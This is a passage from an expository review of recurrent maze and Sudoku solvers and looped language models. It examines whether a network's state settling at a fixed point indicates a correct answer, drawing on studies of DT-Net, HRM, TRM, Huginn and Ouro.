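Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, examined these endings more closely. They took the best maze network from each of the two earlier studies, calling Bansal and colleagues' network DT-Net and Anil and colleagues' network PI-Net. Both networks have 0.78 million adjustable weights and trained on the same 50,000 9 × 9 mazes, in which the start is always at a dead end and only one route connects any two points.

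Knutson and colleagues first tested both networks on new mazes of this type, with 100 at each of ten sizes from 9 × 9 to 99 × 99. After 3,000 steps, DT-Net solved them all. PI-Net solved nearly all the mazes up to 59 × 59, but its accuracy declined on larger ones. Its results were the same after 1,000 steps as after 3,000, so more steps would probably not have helped.

To find out how the runs ended, they recorded the states from step 3,001 to step 3,400 and used a method from topology, the mathematics of shape. The method in effect draws a ball around each recorded state and lets all the balls grow. It counts the separate pieces the balls form and the loops that enclose a hole, ignoring any that exist only for a narrow range of ball sizes. A state at rest gives one piece and no loops. A state that jumps back and forth between two points gives two pieces and no loops, and one that jumps between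 two rings gives two pieces and two loops.

The table shows how many of the 100 runs at each maze size ended in each way.

| Network and ending | 9 × 9 | 19 × 19 | 29 × 29 | 39 × 39 | 49 × 49 | 59 × 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DT-Net, fixed point | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DT-Net, two points | 79 | 88 | 95 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| DT-Net, two rings | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| DT-Net, other | 6 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
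| PI-Net, fixed point | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

DT-Net settled in only 15 of 600 runs, yet with this many steps it solves every maze of this type. PI-Net reached a fixed point on every 69 × 69 maze tested but didn't solve all of them.

A network's state can keep cycling while its answer stays constant, if every state in the cycle gives the same readout. Suppose a state of two numbers alternates between (4, 2) and (2, 4). A readout that adds the numbers gives 6 every time, while one that reports the first number gives 4, 2, 4, 2. DT-Net's state has 128 numbers for every pixel, and its readout reduces them to a choice between "on the route" and "off the route", so a huge number of states give the same route. Training rewarded the network only for the route, so nothing pushed it to settle on one of these states rather than move among them.

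This may explain why the networks of Bansal and colleagues appeared to converge. As a state approaches a two-point cycle, its steps can shrink at first and then level off at the distance between the two points. Someone who saw only the shrinking might expect it to continue to zero. A program that stopped only when DT-Net's state stopped changing would run forever on most mazes, long after the answer was ready.

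The networks may behave differently partly because of how they run. DT-Net repeats its plain update, while PI-Net uses Broyden's method, which searches for a fixed point. The original code appears to have limited this solver to 40 stored past states, and with that setting PI-Net failed on every 49 × 49 maze. When Knutson and colleagues raised the limit to 1,000, the same weights did well at that size. PI-Net's remaining errors could therefore come partly from the solver, not only from what the network learned.

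Knutson and colleagues report no correlation between how a run ended and whether its answer was right. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because DT-Net was right on every maze and PI-Net settled on every maze, so neither network varied in both respects, as a correlation requires. The individual cases are more informative. PI-Net's errors show that a network can settle on a wrong route, and DT-Net's successes show that a network can find the right route without settling. One task is enough to establish both points, because a single counterexample disproves a general rule, but it doesn't show how common such cases are in other networks, such as language models, some of which also cycle.

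### Does DT-Net fill in dead ends?

Dead-end filling is a simple way to solve a maze. It fills in every open square that has only one open neighbour, except the start and finish, and repeats this until no such squares remain.

Suppose the route runs from the start through squares A and B to the finish, and a side passage leads from A to C and then to D, where it stops. D has only one open neighbour, so the first round fills it. That leaves C with only one open neighbour, so the second round fills C, and only the route remains. If there is also an opening between D and B, then A, B, D and C form a loop in which every square has at least two open neighbours, so the method fills nothing and its output includes the whole loop.

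The method settles in both mazes, because another round would change nothing, but it reaches the right answer in the first and a wrong one in the second. An exact program for dead-end filling would therefore clearly work on the structure of its input, yet could still settle on an error.

Knutson and colleagues noticed that DT-Net also leaves loops in its answers. They ran it and a dead-end-filling program on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with varying numbers of loops, and the outputs were identical on 98.8 per cent of them, including mazes on which both gave the same wrong answer. The shared errors matter most, because a maze without loops has only one route and every correct solver agrees with dead-end filling there. A network using some other method would be unlikely to make the same mistakes pixel for pixel.

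The method also suits DT-Net's design. Each step applies five layers of small filters, so information can travel at most five pixels per step. Whether a square is a dead end depends only on its neighbours, and a longer side passage takes more rounds to fill. This would explain why the network needs more steps for bigger mazes but no further training.

A change that a person would hardly notice casts doubt on this explanation. In the training mazes, the start has one open neighbour. When Knutson and colleagues allowed it to have several, in mazes that still had no loops, DT-Net's accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes dropped from 100 to 72 per cent, and PI-Net's dropped from 100 to 94 per cent. Dead-end filling solves all such mazes.

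Inui, Konishi and Kawahara (2026), in *Invariant-Measure Reasoners*, later tested DT-Net on 1,000 mazes from 9 × 9 to 99 × 99 and grouped the results by the start's number of open neighbours. After 5,000 steps, DT-Net had solved all 104 mazes with one open neighbour, 78 per cent of the 800 with two, 25 per cent of the 95 with three, and not the only maze with four.

A local cue might be responsible. In training, the square next to the start was always on the route, so a network could learn to mark whatever lies beside the start. When the start has two or three open neighbours, that rule would also mark squares in dead ends. Knutson and colleagues find that mistakes are often at or beside the start, which fits this guess. But the rule doesn't explain why some wrong answers leave out long stretches of the route, and they found no clear pattern overall.

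DT-Net most plausibly runs something close to dead-end filling but also relies on a feature of its training mazes, a mixed result of the kind that Beckmann and Queloz lead us to expect. Most of the evidence comes from comparing outputs. Knutson and colleagues say only that DT-Net "emulates" the algorithm, because a closer match would require its intermediate states to follow the algorithm's steps. They cite some evidence for this from earlier work. PI-Net's answers often look like those of dead-end filling with pieces missing, so its exact agreement with the program is low.

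The researchers then trained new networks on mazes with loops. Giving each wall just a 1 per cent chance of being opened raised overall accuracy sharply, especially for the DT-Net design. However, as the researchers added more loops, the networks became worse at solving mazes larger than those in training, and their answers no longer matched any algorithm the researchers could identify. The researchers suggest that the original networks may have learned the simplest algorithm that fits mazes without loops.

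### Answers averaged over a moving state

The readout sometimes changes as the state moves. In the last 100 of DT-Net's 5,000 steps, its answer changed at least once on 6 per cent of the mazes whose start had two neighbours, and on 17 per cent of those whose start had three. A user who stopped the network one step later might get a different route.

Inui and colleagues deal with this by reading the answer from all the states a run has visited. If g(s) is the list of scores that the readout gives to state s, their answer after T steps comes from the average

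z(T) = (g(s₁) + g(s₂) + ... + g(s_T)) / T

They then choose the highest-scoring option for each square. If the state alternates between two points, each eventually makes up half of the average. An update swaps the two points but leaves their shares at one half. Such an unchanging distribution over states is called an invariant measure, which gives the method its name. A fixed point is the special case in which one state makes up the whole distribution.

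Suppose the network alternates between two states. In one, the score for marking a square is 3 higher than the score for leaving it blank, and in the other it is 1 lower. The ordinary readout would mark the square at every second step. The average difference is 1 in favour of marking, so the averaged answer will eventually mark the square and keep it marked, even though the state never settles. If the square should be blank, the averaged answer will then stay wrong.

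They tested the idea on 30 × 30 mazes, using the maze-solving design of Huang and colleagues. They trained it with and without extra positions in the state that correspond to no square of the maze. They counted a run as settled if the relative change in its state stayed below 5 per cent throughout the last 64 of 512 steps. The table gives percentages, and "right throughout" means the answer was correct at each of those 64 steps.

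| Answer read from | Extra positions | Runs still moving | Settled runs right throughout | Moving runs right throughout | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last state | yes | 14.7 | 98.5 | 16.3 | 89.4 |
| Last state | no | 18.6 | 99.9 | 11.7 | 82.9 |
| Average | yes | 3.6 | 99.8 | 71.9 | 98.8 |
| Average | no | 50.8 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |

In the networks that answered from their last state, almost every run that settled was right throughout, and few of the others were. In the networks that trained with averaged answers and had no extra positions, about half the runs had not settled, and nearly all of those were right too. The design and the task were the same, so how well settling predicts a right answer depends on how the network learned to produce its answer.

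The figures have large uncertainties. The first row describes one released network, and each of the others averages three training runs that differed a great deal. In the last row, the share of moving runs has a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. A state that moved during 64 steps might also settle later. An averaged answer is steady partly because, after 500 steps, a new state contributes only about a five-hundredth of the average. The high accuracy is therefore better evidence for the method than the steadiness is.

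Retraining only the readout, without changing the updates, can make answers steadier without making most of them correct. For DT-Net on mazes whose start had three neighbours, averaging cut the share of answers that changed from 17 to 1 per cent. The share that were right throughout rose only from 25 to 28 per cent, while the share that were wrong throughout rose from 58 to 70 per cent.

Training a whole network with averaged answers also raised accuracy on Sudoku, from 96 to 99 per cent. But when Inui and colleagues retrained only the readout, accuracy fell from 96.2 to 95.4 per cent. After this retraining, the averaged answer was the same wrong grid at each of the last 64 steps in four-fifths of the runs whose state was still moving.

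## Sudoku solvers that settle on wrong grids

We can recognise a wrong Sudoku grid without knowing the right one, because the right grid must have each digit from 1 to 9 once in every row, column and 3 × 3 box, and must keep the digits given as clues. Researchers have tested many recent puzzle-solving networks on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard puzzles with exactly one solution each. Some of these networks settle on grids that break the rules.

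### A network trained on the assumption that it settles

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced HRM, a network with 27 million weights trained on about 1,000 examples. HRM runs for up to 16 rounds, called segments, and receives the puzzle in each one. Within a segment, a fast module updates four times and a slow module twice, and the slow module's state then passes to the next segment. A separate trained output determines whether HRM halts early.

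Training compares HRM's grid with the right answer after every segment, a method called deep supervision. *Random Recursive Models* (2026), which presents a related design, reports that deep supervision seems to be a main driver of performance on Sudoku-Extreme.

HRM adjusts its weights using a shortcut called the one-step gradient. This traces the weights' effect back through only the latest segment, rather than through every earlier step, and treats the state that entered that segment as given.

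Wang and colleagues justify the shortcut by assuming that HRM stops updating its state once that state gives the correct answer, so that the state is a fixed point. At a fixed point z* of the update F, a small change in the weights θ moves the fixed point by

dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ dF/dθ

where J is the Jacobian. This is the formula for a fixed point's sensitivity to its input, with the weights in place of the input. If J is close to zero, the first factor is close to I, which leaves dF/dθ, the effect within a single segment.

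For example, the update 0.5h + w, where w is a weight, has its fixed point at 2w, so a small increase in w raises the fixed point by twice as much. The shortcut holds h constant and gives only the direct effect, which is half the true one. For 0.9h + w, it gives a tenth of the true effect. Both have the right sign, so training would still move w in the right direction. But if the state is not at a fixed point, the formula does not apply and the shortcut loses this justification.

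HRM solved 55 per cent of the test puzzles. The early-2025 language models that Wang and colleagues compared it with solved none.

### Correct answers that do not last

In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Zirui Ren and Ziming Liu tested the fixed-point assumption. The assumption seemed to hold on the hard puzzles, because once HRM had produced the right grid, later segments did not change it. According to Ren and Liu, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) had also verified the assumption on Sudoku-Extreme in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, but did not notice that it fails elsewhere.

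Ren and Liu made very easy puzzles by blanking out one row, or even one cell, of a finished grid. HRM kept a correct answer on only about 75 per cent of them. In one example with a blank row, its grid was right after the first two segments and then became wrong. Sometimes it never produced the right grid, even with a single blank cell. This can happen because HRM's design doesn't protect the clues, so a segment can overwrite a digit that was already correct.

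A person who can solve the hardest Sudokus can also fill in one missing digit, so HRM's failures suggest that it does not build its solutions from the simple steps a person would use. Ren and Liu trace the failures to training. HRM trained only on very hard puzzles, and the one-step gradient in effect trains each segment to solve such a puzzle in one go. A segment receives a nearly complete grid only if earlier segments have solved most of the puzzle, which seldom happens until late in training.

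To fix this, Ren and Liu added a copy of each training puzzle with a random share of its blanks filled in. The retrained network no longer failed on the easy puzzles or drifted away from right answers, and its accuracy on the hard ones rose to 59.9 per cent. HRM had to learn to stay at a correct answer, and the original training puzzles gave it too little opportunity to do so. When Ren and Liu plotted the retrained network's states in two dimensions, puzzles with the same cells blank but different digits produced nearly identical paths, which suggests that the network had come to rely less on particular digits.

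### Four ways a run can go

Ren and Liu then followed HRM's state through individual hard puzzles and found four patterns.

| What the state does | The grid |
|---|---|
| Reaches a resting state within a few segments | right |
| Lingers near one point for many segments, then jumps | wrong, then suddenly right |
| Wanders or oscillates | wrong |
| Converges to a fixed point | wrong |

The last pattern is a spurious fixed point, like those in associative memories.

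The average error over all the test puzzles falls smoothly from segment to segment, but in individual runs the error usually drops to a fairly low level and either stays there or, after many segments, falls to zero almost at once. The average can fall smoothly because different puzzles are solved at different times. If one of ten puzzles is suddenly solved in each of ten segments, the average falls steadily even though no single puzzle improves gradually.

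Ren and Liu mapped one of the puzzles that end in a sudden jump. It has a right and a wrong resting state near each other. When HRM started closer to the right one, it produced the right grid in one or two segments. When it started closer to the wrong one, it stayed in that wrong state for a varying number of segments, sometimes for the whole run.

HRM's updates involve no randomness, so a state inside the basin of a stable fixed point can never leave it. If a state lingers somewhere and then jumps away, it was never in the basin of an attractor there. It was probably near a slow point of the kind that Sussillo and Barak describe. A program that halted when the changes became small might stop there and return a wrong grid that HRM would have corrected in a few more segments.

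### Counting broken rules

To explain why HRM lingers at particular wrong grids, Ren and Liu define a conflict count. For each row, column and box, and for each digit, they count how often the digit appears and add the number of appearances beyond the first:

E = sum over all rows, columns, boxes and digits of max(count − 1, 0)

The count is zero exactly when the grid obeys the rules. For example, a smaller Sudoku with the digits 1 to 4 and 2 × 2 boxes might have a solution with the rows 1234, 3412, 2143 and 4321, and the puzzle might leave only the first two cells of the top row blank.

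| Top row | Repeats in rows | Repeats in columns | Repeats in boxes | Conflict count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 2 3 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 1 3 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 1 3 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 2 3 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The second grid has the two missing digits the wrong way round. Changing only one of them raises the count, to 3 if the new digit is the right one for that cell and to 4 otherwise. The grid is therefore a local minimum, and a method that changed one cell at a time and never accepted a higher count would stay there forever. To reach the solution, the method would have to let the count rise from 2 to 3 before it falls to 0.

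For the puzzle with two competing resting states, Ren and Liu similarly found that the wrong state lay at a shallow local minimum of the conflict count. Along the straight line from it to the right one, the count first rose slightly and then dropped to zero. They say it would be premature to conclude that HRM minimises this count. Their map covers a single puzzle and a flat slice through a state space with hundreds of dimensions, so there may be paths around the rise that the slice doesn't show.

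### From 55 to 97 per cent

If HRM gets stuck at wrong grids, having it attempt each puzzle several times in different ways should help. Adding random noise to its state mostly disrupted the computation, so Ren and Liu varied the puzzle and the weights instead.

- Relabelling exchanges the digits throughout a puzzle, for example turning every 1 into a 7 and every 7 into a 1. The solution changes in the same way, so one can translate it back. They used nine relabelled versions of each puzzle.
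- Bootstrapping runs the puzzle through ten copies of the network saved at different times in the second half of training, about 1,000 training steps apart.
- Data mixing is the retraining with partly filled puzzles.

With relabelling and bootstrapping, the final answer is a majority vote among the runs that halted within the limit.

| Method | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Original HRM | 55.0 |
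| Bootstrapping | 64.2 |
| Relabelling | 73.2 |
| Bootstrapping and relabelling | 85.4 |
| Data mixing | 59.9 |
| Data mixing and bootstrapping | 79.3 |
| Data mixing and relabelling | 78.4 |
| All three | 96.9 |

Relabelling alone adds 18 percentage points without changing any weights. Bootstrapping adds 9, so the copies of the network must differ considerably in which puzzles they solve, and the final copy must miss some that earlier copies solve.

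The same methods raised accuracy on a set of hard 30 × 30 mazes from 74.5 to 93.3 per cent, but for a different reason. When HRM found the route through a maze, it nearly always did so early, and most failures came from a state that kept changing. Wrong attractors, which caused many of the Sudoku failures, also occurred in mazes but were rarer.

### Is the network guessing?

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM "guesses" the first fixed point it encounters and then gets trapped there. They say this is closer to guessing than to reasoning, which they take to mean approaching a solution gradually.

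Relabelling the digits provides the best support for this view. The digits in a Sudoku are only names, so a solver that relied only on the puzzle's structure should do equally well under any labelling. HRM solves some puzzles under one labelling but not another, even though its training included transformed puzzles. It therefore fails a basic test of processing, which is whether a network still finds the answer when the problem changes only on the surface.

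But some methods that clearly use the rules would fail this test too. A backtracking program puts the lowest permitted digit into the first blank cell, moves on to the next, and goes back to change an earlier choice whenever it gets stuck. Every step applies the rules of Sudoku, but relabelling the digits changes the order in which the program tries them, and so how long it takes. If we stopped it after a fixed number of steps, relabelling would change which puzzles it solved. Its grid could also stay far from the solution until shortly before the end, so a sudden success does not show that the earlier steps were useless.

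HRM's error curve has the same limitation. It measures how far the decoded grid is from the right answer, so it doesn't show progress in the state that the readout does not yet use. In a hard Sudoku, one deduction can determine most of the remaining cells. A solver that worked towards that deduction for ten steps would show little improvement during those steps and a large improvement after them.

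The wrong grids are evidence against mere surface matching. A puzzle with 55 blank cells has about 3 × 10^52 possible fillings, and almost all of them break the rules many times. To produce one with few conflicts, a network has to take account of which digits share a row, column or box, so even HRM's wrong answers depend on the structure of the puzzle.

HRM therefore seems to process the puzzle without a reliable search strategy. Ren and Liu did not test whether its state contains intermediate results, such as the digits still possible in a particular cell, or whether changing one of these results would change the grid accordingly. Such tests would be more decisive than the shape of the error curve.

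A designer can also remove a network's sensitivity to labels. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes networks in which, as the name indicates, swapping symbols in the input swaps the same symbols in the output. Such a network would pass the relabelling test before training, so passing would not show that it had learned anything about Sudoku.

### A smaller network with less theory

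HRM's success doesn't seem to depend on its two modules or on the fixed-point assumption. Ren and Liu report that Ge and colleagues removed the hierarchy of fast and slow modules and found that it contributed little. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) replaced the two modules with a single two-layer network of at most 7 million weights, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) explains that TRM still keeps two states. It updates one several times using the puzzle and the other state, then uses the result to update the other.

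TRM's best version solved 87.4 per cent of the Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. In a comparison of recent designs, Zela and colleagues classify HRM as approximating a fixed point and TRM as having no fixed-point component. If that classification is right, a network can do much better than HRM without relying on the fixed-point argument Wang and colleagues used to justify HRM's training.

### Halting when the state settles

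In 2026, Movahedi and colleagues used the fixed-point idea differently, as a rule for when to stop. Their network halts when the largest difference between its state and the update's output, divided by the largest number in that output, falls below 0.1. If the difference stops shrinking for several steps, the program increases the damping. The network solved 94.2 per cent of the Sudoku-Extreme puzzles without a hierarchy or a separately trained halting output. It also used more steps on puzzles with more blank cells, so settling time gave some indication of difficulty.

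In *Reasoning on the Simplex*, Daulbaev, Glazkov and colleagues (2026) checked whether this network halts at fixed points. They ran the published version on 1,000 puzzles, and it solved 89 per cent. By the time it halted, the relative change per step had not fallen below 0.001 in any run, and the median was 0.031. They let it continue for 8,000 steps on 128 puzzles. On 75 per cent of these, they still estimated that an update would amplify some small disturbances, though they caution that their numerical estimate is not exact.

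They examined one correctly solved puzzle. Near the state where the network halted, the largest eigenvalues were about −0.13 ± 1.03i, with an absolute value of 1.04, so a disturbance in these directions circles and slowly grows. The disturbance would have shrunk if each step had moved the state less than 96.6 per cent of the way to the network's new output, but the program was still moving it about 99 per cent of the way when it halted. The network had found the right grid without coming to rest, much as DT-Net does on mazes. Movahedi and colleagues' rule therefore usually detects a state that is changing fairly little, which can be useful for deciding when to stop even if the state never reaches a fixed point.

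Zela and colleagues, who keep the state on a sphere, report 96.6 per cent, but they trained on five times as many distinct puzzles as Movahedi and colleagues. When they trained Movahedi and colleagues' design under their own conditions, it reached only 78.4 per cent, 16 points below its published figure. That gap is much larger than the differences between most of the recent designs, so the published figures are a poor basis for ranking them.

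Zela and colleagues also varied how strongly the puzzle influences each step. Their network moves the state a fraction λ of the way towards the input before every update. One Sudoku network had learned a λ of 0.47. They set λ to different values without retraining and ran the network without damping on 32 puzzles, from eight starting states each. At 0.47 it reached an attracting fixed point on 91 per cent of the puzzles. At 0.1 it did not converge. Above 0.7 it converged within a few steps. Above 0.8 all eight starts ended in the same state on every puzzle, but this state no longer solved the puzzle.

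The reason is probably that a large λ erases most of what the earlier steps did. If λ were 1, every step would start again from the input alone and produce the same result. The change makes settling faster and independent of the starting state by removing the repeated computation that produced the right answers.

The position of the settled state was more informative. On 512 puzzles, Zela and colleagues measured the angle between each cell's final state and its input. For cells with clues, the angle was about 52 degrees when the network had solved the puzzle and 65 degrees when it had not, with almost no overlap. For blank cells, the angles were about 88 and 92 degrees. One can therefore use the angle to detect a wrong answer without knowing the solution, but only after using puzzles with known solutions to learn which angles indicate errors.

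### Training the right answers to be attractors

In *Flow Reasoning Models*, Helbling, Bryutkin and colleagues show how training can create or remove the connection between settling on a grid and getting it right. They start with a network that turns random noise into a completed grid in small steps. At each step, it predicts the probability of each digit in every cell. This basic version solved 13.1 per cent of the puzzles.

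They then gave the network its own previous prediction as an extra input, so it could revise its grid repeatedly. Accuracy rose to 32.6 per cent and levelled off. With more steps, the predictions changed less and less but moved further from the right answer, as the network became more confident in wrong grids.

Helbling and colleagues attribute this to a difference between training and use. During training, the extra input was a prediction the network had made in a single pass from a noisy version of the right grid. In use, it came from many passes and contained accumulated errors that the network had not been trained to correct. Their remedy, Fixed-Point Forcing, is to run the network for several steps during training and use the resulting prediction as the extra input. Average accuracy rose to 99.2 per cent, and the best version reached 99.5 per cent.

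They also measured how well the size of the latest change separates right grids from wrong ones. They used the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right grid has a smaller change than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUROC was 0.50 before Fixed-Point Forcing, which is no better than chance, and 1.00 after it, which is perfect separation.

The two networks had the same architecture and training objective, so only differences in how they were trained explain why settling was strong evidence of a correct grid in one and no evidence in the other. The remedy adds a second stage of 100,000 training steps, which might account for part of the gain in accuracy. Helbling and colleagues warn that convergence is not "a formal certificate of correctness". A network that solves more than 99 per cent of its puzzles also leaves very few wrong final grids on which to test the signal.

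On an easier set of Sudokus, feeding back the predictions without the remedy raised accuracy from about 30 to 99 per cent. Someone who tested the method only on those puzzles might not have discovered that it could settle confidently on wrong grids.

Daulbaev and colleagues make the state a grid of probabilities. Each blank cell starts with equal probabilities for all nine digits, and the clues stay fixed. The most probable digit in each cell is the current answer. The state always consists of valid probabilities, so a fixed point exists for any weights. Training makes the right grid reachable by starting some runs from random probabilities and varying the number of steps. Because the number of steps varies, an answer that the network reaches and then changes counts as an error.

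This network solved 95.1 per cent of 422,786 test puzzles. It got 96.9 per cent of cells right overall, so the grids it failed to solve had, on average, more than half their cells wrong. Daulbaev and colleagues report that on a few puzzles the network settles on a stable but wrong grid.

The table lists the reported accuracies on Sudoku-Extreme, with one run per puzzle, and the figures other researchers got when they tested the same designs.

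| Network | Reported (%) | Tested by others (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0 | 64.1 |
| TRM, best version | 87.4 | 84.1 |
| Huang and colleagues | 93.0 | 98.7 |
| Movahedi and colleagues | 94.2 | 78.4 |
| Daulbaev and colleagues | 95.1 | none |
| Zela and colleagues | 96.6 | none |
| Helbling and colleagues | 99.5 | none |

The figures of 64.1, 84.1 and 98.7 come from Helbling and colleagues and are the best results at any amount of computation, which for Huang and colleagues' design can include several runs per puzzle.

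### Checking the grid instead of the state

Because every puzzle in Sudoku-Extreme has only one solution, a complete grid that obeys the rules and keeps all the clues must be the right one. Checking the rules and the clues therefore detects every stable wrong grid without an answer key. The rules take 243 counts to check, one for each of the nine digits in each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes. Ren and Liu's conflict count would be enough to check the rules, but HRM's grids must also be compared with the clues, because HRM can overwrite them and could in principle produce a valid grid that solves a different puzzle.

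Daulbaev and colleagues tried a readout that enforces a weaker form of the Sudoku rules by making the probabilities for each digit add up to 1 in every row, column and box. On 23,680 puzzles, accuracy was 94.99 per cent with this constraint and 94.95 per cent without it. The constraint does not guarantee a valid grid. On an empty board, for example, all the sums equal 1 if every digit has a probability of one ninth in every cell.

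They suggest restarting the network and choosing the run whose grid breaks the fewest rules, but they have not tested this. Huang and colleagues already use restarts, and choose the run whose state changes least. With 128 restarts per puzzle, this raised their accuracy from 93.0 to 99.8 per cent, so among runs of that network, settling is a very good guide to the right answer. Checking the rules would do at least as well on the same runs, because it would find a correct grid whenever any run had produced one.

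One could also check the grid after every step and stop as soon as it breaks no rules and keeps the clues. HRM would then keep the right answers that it now finds but later overwrites on easy puzzles, and the solver would not need to settle.

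## Language models that loop their layers

If settling were a sign that a language model had worked out what to write next, it would be even more useful than it is in puzzle solvers, because a wrong sentence usually doesn't break a rule that anyone can check, as a wrong Sudoku grid does. Several looped language models are now public, including Huginn, Ouro and Parcae, so researchers have been able to check whether it is.

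### How a token passes through the loop

A language model processes text as tokens and calculates a probability for every possible next token. In an ordinary transformer, the standard design, each token's state passes once through a stack of different layers. Each layer has an attention part, which determines how much a token's state takes from the states of earlier tokens, and a part that transforms each state separately.

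Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built Huginn from three groups of layers.

1. Two opening layers turn the text into a list of numbers, e, for each token.
2. A block of four layers combines e with the current state and outputs a new state. The model starts from random numbers and repeats this block.
3. Two closing layers turn the last state into probabilities for the next token.

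With 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model has only eight distinct layers. Huginn has input injection because e enters every loop.

Huginn is trained to predict the next token, using a random number of loops that averages about 32. The training objective doesn't directly reward settling, whereas a deep equilibrium model's output is a fixed point by definition. But Huginn must predict well whether it stops after 20 loops or 40, so training somewhat favors reaching a good state and staying there.

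Two earlier attempts to train Huginn failed. In one, the state became the same for every token in a text. In the other, the block learned to ignore the state it received, so the model predicted equally well with 1 loop and with 32. A block that completely ignores its previous state reaches its fixed point after one loop, the fastest possible, and gains nothing from further loops.

### States that settle, circle or drift

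Geiping and colleagues ran the successful version for 128 loops and measured how far each earlier state was from the last one. The distance shrank at different rates for different tokens, and especially slowly for the phrase "really wrong" in one question. Three identical tokens, each standing for a dot, also behaved differently, so the rate depends on the context as well as on the token.

Geiping and colleagues then plotted the paths of individual tokens' states along the six directions in which the states varied most. Many tokens converged to a fixed point. The state for the "3" in a word problem about a three-egg omelette circled, and the state for "wrong" drifted steadily in one direction. The same patterns appeared from different random starting states. They suggest that circling might help with arithmetic and that the model might use steady drift to count its loops, but they base these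 ideas on a few examples and didn't test them.

Such cases seem to be rare. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) classified the path of every token in the test questions of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. About 0.02 per cent of Huginn's tokens failed to reach a fixed point. The figure was 0.14 per cent with the long introductory instructions that Geiping and colleagues had used for their plots of circles.

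However, the rule for a fixed point was loose. It required a state's cosine similarity to the last state to be at least 0.95 in nine-tenths of the loops, so a state could keep circling within 18 degrees of its final direction and still count as settled. Blayney and colleagues chose the thresholds by eye and warn that the percentages depend on them.

Geiping and colleagues also used settling to stop early. Their program compares the next-token probabilities after two successive loops and stops when they differ by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of less than 0.0005. Unlike the state-based halting rules in some puzzle solvers, this rule tests the readout, so it can stop a run whose state is still circling. On a conversation benchmark, early stopping lowered the score only from 5.63 to 5.56.

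The number of loops Huginn ran before stopping varied by subject, averaging 3.5 more for questions about moral scenarios than for questions about high school mathematics. The stopping rule measures how soon the prediction of each token stops changing, so the moral questions may have been harder, or the wording of mathematical answers may just be more predictable.

### A settled loop repeats its operations

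Blayney and colleagues compared four looped models on 256 GSM8K problems, each followed by its solution. One was a retrofitted Llama, an ordinary trained language model converted so that its middle layers loop. The researchers again measured the distance to the state after 128 loops.

| Model | Opening, looped and closing layers | Loops in training | Input injection | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
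| Huginn | 2, 4, 2 | 32 on average | yes | settles quickly |
| Retrofitted Llama | 4, 6, 4 | 32 on average | yes | settles quickly |
| Parcae, 770 million weights | 6, 6, 6 | 8 on average | yes | settles quickly |
| Ouro, 1.4 billion weights | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | no | keeps drifting |

Ouro's steps also shrink to a low level, even though the state never reaches a fixed point. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, used the steps alone to judge settling. They counted a token as settled if its last steps were less than a quarter as long as its first ones. Over six loops, 10 to 19 per cent of tokens met this rule in the Ouro model with 1.4 billion weights, and 93 to 96 per cent did in the model with 2.6 billion. As with the image classifiers, shrinking steps don't show that the larger model's state would come to rest.

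After a looped model settles, its layers still change the state within each loop. Suppose a loop has two layers, one that halves the state and one that then adds 3. Together they perform the update 0.5h + 3, so the state approaches 6 at the end of each loop and 3 between the two layers. Once the model settles, the state keeps alternating between these values, but someone who checks it only once per loop will see a constant value.

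Blayney and colleagues prove that if the whole loop has reached a fixed point, so has the state after each layer, however many layers there are, though these fixed points can all differ. They also prove that a layer's attention can change between loops by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the state. Once the state has settled, each layer therefore draws on the same earlier tokens in the same proportions on every loop.

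They measured how evenly each layer spreads its attention over the earlier tokens to find out what the repeated operations resemble. In ordinary language models, this spread changes with depth in a characteristic way as the layers move from combining information across tokens to choosing the next word. Three of the looped models go through much the same stages within each loop. The correlation with a comparable ordinary model was 0.89 for the retrofitted Llama, 0.81 for Parcae and 0.47 for Ouro, but −0.24 for Huginn.

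The retrofitted Llama probably inherited its stages of computation from the ordinary model it came from, but Parcae and Ouro were trained as looped models from the start. Ouro therefore developed its recognisable stages itself, and it did so without settling. Huginn settles but lacks such stages, which Blayney and colleagues attribute to its normalisation, a rescaling of the state within every layer. The comparison shows that a model can organise its computation in stages whether or not its state settles, though resembling an ordinary model doesn't prove that it has processed its input, since ordinary models can match surface features too.

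When Ouro runs far beyond the four loops it was trained with, its stages drift from their trained form, while the retrofitted Llama's stages stay the same.

Settling also doesn't guarantee that a model can recover from a disturbance. Olszowiec and colleagues found that LoopUS, a model with a built-in mechanism that smooths its steps, settles on nearly every token, as Huginn does. They then added random noise to the starting state at the last token of a prompt. When the noise was four times the size of the state, LoopUS and the Ouro models produced broken text or wrote about something unrelated. Huginn, Parcae and a retrofitted model named Rec-OLMo remained about as fluent and as relevant as before, even when the noise was 50 times the size.

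LoopUS and Ouro lack input injection, so noise can overwrite their only copy of the prompt. The other three models have input injection and were also trained from random starting states.

### Settling before training, and a misleading measure

Blayney and colleagues also ran untrained 12-layer looped models with random weights. With input injection, the models settled under all the normalisation schemes tested except Ouro's. Without injection, none was stable. As with untrained image networks, the design alone can produce settling, though some of the 16-layer models with injection oscillated.

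Part of the reason is visible if we separate the update into a linear part and the rest:

h(t+1) = A h(t) + B e + (everything else)

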